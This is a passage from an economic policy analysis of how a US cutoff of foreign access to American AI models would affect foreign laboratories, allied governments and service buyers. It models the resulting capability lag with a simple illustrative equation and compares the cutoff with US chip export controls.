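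Specialists could write solutions too, but slowly. At two hours each, 5,000 solutions would take 50 people five weeks, and the 1.6 million useful examples assumed earlier for a large campaign would take about 1,600 people a year. Specialists therefore make sense mainly for small sets of problems that no available model can solve. In mathematics and programming, the laboratory can skip written solutions and use reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check, if it has enough chips.

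The laboratory could switch to an open-weight judge such as GPT-OSS-120B for grading. That might take days, plus some time to check that the new grader doesn't reward different habits from the old one. Losing the American models would matter most in subjects where the laboratory's own model had become too good for an open-weight judge to rank its drafts.

Engineers would have to use a slower coding agent, though it might cost less. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* reports speeds of 32.9 tokens a second for Kimi K3 and 73.4 for Claude Fable 5. At those speeds, a 100,000-token job would take 51 minutes instead of 23. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, gives output prices of $3.48 per million tokens for DeepSeek's V4-Pro and $50 for Fable 5. A weaker agent may need more attempts and more supervision, so the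 saving could be smaller than those prices suggest.

If only one American company withdrew its models, the simplest replacement would be another American company's model. Gordon reports that during the June withdrawal, Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for cyber defence. Ten days later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at Washington's request. A second American supplier protects a customer against one company's decisions but much less against the US government's.

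### How safe the open-weight fallback is

Most of these substitutes depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish their weights. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they would cover the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology, but not access through an API. The June order did nearly the opposite. It stopped Anthropic from serving foreigners but did not restrict open-weight models. If both governments used such powers, the Seoul laboratory could lose both Claude and the next Kimi's weights. It could still use Kimi's API, but that would send its data to China.

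Beijing does not seem to want to end open releases. In July, the leaders of Chinese laboratories told visitors that they felt no government pressure to close their weights. On 22 October, an account affiliated with Chinese state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). But because companies have to register, the government could also refuse them.

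Washington might also restrict the fallback, Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that it considered limiting access to them, and warn that an allied country could find both its American and Chinese options under American jurisdiction. They advise keeping copies of the weights and enough computers to run them. Neither Washington nor Beijing can recall a model that a laboratory has already downloaded, but the copy will not improve.

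### A simple model of the lag

A small equation helps to show how a cutoff would affect a developer over time. Its numbers are invented for illustration and do not describe any real company. Let L be the developer's lag behind the American frontier in months. Each month, L changes by

1 − a − bL.

The 1 is the month of progress the frontier makes every month. The developer's own work recovers a fraction *a* of that month. The last term, *bL*, is what the developer gains by copying and learning from the leader. It grows with the lag because a developer further behind has more left to learn.

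With a = 0.7 and b = 0.05, the lag settles at 6 months. Own work recovers 0.7 of each month and the pull of the leader recovers the remaining 0.3. If a or b then changes, the lag moves from its old value L₀ towards a new one, L* = (1 − a) / b, and after t months it is

L(t) = L* + (L₀ − L*) × e^(−bt).

| What happens | a | b | Lag after a year | Lag eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access continues | 0.7 | 0.05 | 6.0 months | 6 months |
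| Pull halves | 0.7 | 0.025 | 7.6 months | 12 months |
| Pull disappears | 0.7 | 0 | 9.6 months | keeps growing |
| Pull halves and own work slows | 0.6 | 0.025 | 8.6 months | 16 months |
| Pull halves and own work speeds up | 0.85 | 0.025 | 6.0 months | 6 months |

Halving the pull eventually doubles the lag from 6 months to 12, but the lag takes about 28 months to reach 9. A year after a government cut off access, the lag would have grown by about seven weeks, which is less than the disagreement between the indexes that measure it.

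The forecast depends heavily on *a*, which nobody has measured. A steady lag of 6 months is equally consistent with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.017, or with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.083. If the pull disappeared, the lag after a year would be 7.2 months in the first case and 12 months in the second. Uncertainty about how much distillation has contributed to China's progress therefore makes the effect of a cutoff uncertain too.

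The equation also puts everything the developer learns from the leader into b. A cutoff would remove only part of this, because researchers would still read American papers, change employers and learn from each new release what is possible. The row in which the pull disappears is therefore best read as an upper limit on the effect of a cutoff, as long as the developer's own work doesn't slow down too.

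Losing access might well slow domestic AI development. Engineers would lose Claude's help, and developers would have to switch chips from running experiments to generating training data. New public money or a better supply of chips could speed development up. The last row of the table shows that developers' own work would have to become 21% faster to offset the halving of the pull.

The leader's speed matters as much as the follower's access. If American laboratories doubled their pace and the developer's own work stayed the same, a would fall to 0.35 and the lag would approach 13 months, even with full access. This is more than theoretical, since METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October as before. However, foreign developers also benefit somewhat from better AI tools.

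### Who would lose most

Chinese frontier laboratories are the obvious target of a cutoff and are among the best prepared for it. They have strong models of their own to use as teachers and good software for reinforcement learning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already refuse to serve them, so a new ban would hurt only if it also stopped the resellers. If it reduced the pull by a fifth, their lag in the equation would grow from 6 months to about 6.6 after a year. The main effect would be a greater shortage of chips, since they have used Claude partly to reduce the load on their own.

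A national project in a friendly country starts from a weaker position. If its own work recovers only 0.4 of each month, the same b = 0.05 puts it 12 months behind. Any given percentage cut in b then adds exactly twice as many months to its lag as to the Chinese laboratory's, because it relied on the leader for twice as much of its progress. It is also less likely to get around the ban, since a publicly funded team is unlikely to buy access with stolen cards. If the ban halved its b, its lag would grow by 3.1 months in a year, more than five times the increase for the Chinese laboratory.

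That comparison may be too pessimistic for South Korea and Japan. Their teams already get much of their training text from open-weight models and use American ones mainly for comparison and grading, so they might lose far less than half the boost from American models. If the ban treated all foreigners alike, as the June order did, they would still lose more than the Chinese laboratory. A rule aimed only at companies with Chinese headquarters would not affect the South Korean and Japanese teams.

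Countries that only buy AI services have no AI development to slow down, but a cutoff would disrupt them on the first day. A hospital in Nairobi that uses Claude would have to switch to the best model it could still get, rewrite its software and check the new model's answers. The replacement might be only a few months behind in general ability. Cyber defence would suffer more, because open-weight models lag further behind in hacking, and defenders need the same skills to find flaws before attackers do. Woodward and Rogoyski note that such a country could lose access to frontier models for its own defence and still face attackers with nearly the same abilities, since criminals can use open weights or other people's accounts.

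A broad cutoff of access to American models would do the most immediate damage to customers who obey the rules. Chinese laboratories would probably lose less because they have years of experience using them without permission.

### What foreign governments did in June 2026

The June withdrawal is weak evidence about the effects of a full cutoff. The research firm Gartner (2026) noted that Fable 5 had been available for only three days before the order. Even if every American model had disappeared for those 18 days, a developer's lag would have grown by only about five days, according to the equation with b = 0. The withdrawal is better evidence of how governments and companies react when they lose access.

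Several governments asked for an exception. Britain lobbied the White House for one over the weekend, but a source close to President Trump told *The Telegraph* there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. At the G7 summit days later, leaders discussed giving a limited number of "trusted partners" access to American frontier models, three diplomatic sources told Reuters (*G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). The European Union's cybersecurity agency had also lost access, and The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that Brussels raised the matter with the White House.

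Others concluded that they should depend less on American companies. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said countries would be at fault if they did not "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron called the American reaction "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI as insurance, Newsday (2026) reported. That week his prime minister announced another €655 million for AI and the end of a contract with the American data company Palantir, according to Jucan's *Franța face o nouă mutare în „războiul AI”* (2026). France and Germany then jointly called for European control over AI at a Paris trade fair, Euronews reported in *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech* (2026).

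South Korea's science ministry had obtained access to Mythos through the country's internet security agency, and the order disrupted that work, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Scrambles Over 'Mythos' Export Controls... Sovereign AI Gains Momentum*. The newspaper expected the government to speed up its national model project. Upstage's chief executive, Sung Kim, told reporters that AI had become "a strategic national asset", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic curbs make the case for sovereign AI, Upstage chief says*. Kim was competing for public money at the time, so he had an interest in making that argument.

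Much of this effort predates the order. South Korea launched its competition in 2025, and Britain began investing through its £500 million Sovereign AI Unit in April 2026. The withdrawal made the case for these programmes much stronger, but the announcements don't show how much extra money governments spent because of it.

Foreign developers used the order to advertise their own models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, list three releases that followed it: Zhipu's GLM-5.2 a day later, a Qwen-based model from Rio de Janeiro's city government, and a model from Japan's Sakana AI, which promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". They say all three were responses to American policy. That may be true of the marketing, but a model like GLM-5.2 takes much longer than a day to train.

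Zhipu's shares rose by as much as 48%, according to the Washington Examiner's *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it* (2026). A month later, between 15 and 17 July, they fell 35% as Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Other news also moved markets on those days, but investors seem to have seen another Chinese laboratory as a bigger threat to Zhipu than Anthropic's return.

### What national capability can insure against

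In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski treat training a frontier model and running a good model as separate problems. They think almost any country can afford to do something about running a good model, and they give rough costs.

| What a country pays for | Rough cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic computers to run open-weight or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Losing a foreign service |
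| Models fine-tuned for national languages and needs | Under $10 million each | Neglect by foreign companies |
| Testing of models and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or use what is available |
| Legal control over data and the power to audit systems | Modest | Foreign access to sensitive data |

A determined country can also build a model as capable as last year's. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement would fall about 23-fold in three years, so a model that cost $50 million to train in 2023 would cost around $2 million in 2026. An older model is often good enough for routine cyber defence, such as sorting through logs or deciding which flaws to patch first.

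A model that trails the frontier is not good enough against an attacker with a newer one. Woodward and Rogoyski call a trailing capability "a floor, not parity". To compete at the frontier, a country would need something like a cluster of 100,000 chips, which costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, but it still depends on American chips and has accepted limits on its cooperation with China.

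The cheaper plan of running Kimi on domestic computers would protect a country against losing Claude, but most of those computers would contain American-designed chips. Installed chips would keep working after an export ban, which would give the country time to adjust, but it could not easily add computing capacity.

Woodward and Rogoyski expect uncertain access to AI to produce the same costly duplication as satellite navigation did. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS signals in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. AI may be a harder case, because a national model falls further behind whenever its owner stops paying for the next one, while a navigation system only has to be accurate.

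They advise critical organisations to keep an open-weight model in reserve, practise switching to it regularly, and use two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries. Even if Britain did all this, only an agreement with Washington could guarantee its access to American frontier models.

### Would a cutoff preserve the American lead?

The argument for restriction is that a developer that learns less from the leader falls further behind, and even a few months' delay can be valuable if it gives defenders time to repair software. Woodward and Rogoyski accept a version of this argument. In response to the objection that controls always leak, they say that controls may eventually fail, but slowly, and that a country locked out in the meantime suffers real harm. In the equation, too, reducing b lengthens the lag if a stays the same.

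A cutoff could slow American laboratories by taking away foreign revenue or their own engineers' access. If they became 10% slower, a would rise from 0.7 to 0.78, and the lag after a halving of b would settle at about 9 months rather than 12, eliminating half the extra lead. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading American laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that a ban on foreigners would lock out most of the staff. That overstates the problem, because citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign under the export rules, wherever they were born. Even so, losing a minority of its engineers could easily make a laboratory 10% slower.

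Opponents of restriction go further and claim that it speeds up rivals. According to the equation, a rival's own work would have to speed up by at least 21% to make up for losing half the pull. Chinese laboratories have little new reason to try harder, because American companies excluded them years ago and they already want to be independent. The claim is more convincing for France or South Korea, which had been content to buy much of their AI from the United States. Their new efforts might produce more competitors for American companies but would do little to help China.

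Opponents also argue that customers will move to Chinese open-weight models. The think tank CEPA argues that European and Asian customers are already looking for less erratic suppliers. Kerry (2026) notes in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that the order clashed with the administration's own campaign to export American AI. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, showing that the Chinese open-weight share of its traffic grew from under 2% in late 2024 to roughly 61% among the top models in 2026.

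The order can't have caused most of that growth. Gordon reports that Chinese companies had the four most-used models on OpenRouter in the week the order arrived, which was on a Friday evening. Price is a more likely reason, since Fable 5's output cost about 14 times as much as DeepSeek's. OpenRouter's data also excludes customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and measures tokens rather than spending. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* finds that the use of closed models kept growing over the same period. Fear of another cutoff probably adds to growth that was already strong, though nobody has measured by how much.

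Whether such customers help Chinese laboratories depends on how they use the models. Someone who uses Moonshot's API helps pay for its next model, but someone who downloads Kimi and runs it in Frankfurt may pay Moonshot nothing. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a Shanghai AI conference, found that demand from abroad had become the main source of growth for Chinese laboratories. But a shortage of chips limits how much Moonshot could gain from an American cutoff. After releasing Kimi K3, it had to pause new subscriptions because it couldn't serve everyone.

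### What chip controls did

The best precedent for losing access to American models is Washington's restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, in place since October 2022. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed while the controls were in force.

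The gap might have narrowed faster without the controls, so its narrowing doesn't prove that they failed. Graylin's report from Shanghai contains evidence that they hurt Chinese laboratories. People in the industry told him that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading foreign ones. The laboratories still trained frontier models largely on foreign hardware accessed through partners abroad, and their engineers spent time adapting models to domestic chips. Although he criticizes the policy, Graylin concludes that the controls impose "measurable costs" and that the laboratories are not cleanly getting around them at the frontier.

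Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) attributes China's emphasis on cheap open-weight models largely to American export controls. When Washington later allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying it so that they would order Chinese chips instead, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Graylin worries that such adaptations will last even if a later American government changes the controls.

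Models are easier to replace than chips, which weakens both sides' use of the chip controls as a precedent. Making an advanced chip takes machines and experience that China may need years to acquire. Chinese companies have made a replacement for Claude as a teacher model, though it is a few months behind. Losing access to American models would therefore harm Chinese laboratories less than the chip controls have. It would also give them less reason to change course, because they have already built most of the substitute.

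This makes it odd to restrict models while easing the sale of chips. Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* quotes Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, who called banning Fable while selling China the chips to build its own version "a gift to China". Lambert likewise thinks restricting chip sales would do far more than trying to stop distillation. In the equation, chips mostly raise a, and access to models mostly raises b. If a government halved its rival's b but sold it enough chips to raise a from 0.7 to 0.85, the rival would be as far behind as before, and the government's own allies would have lost access too.
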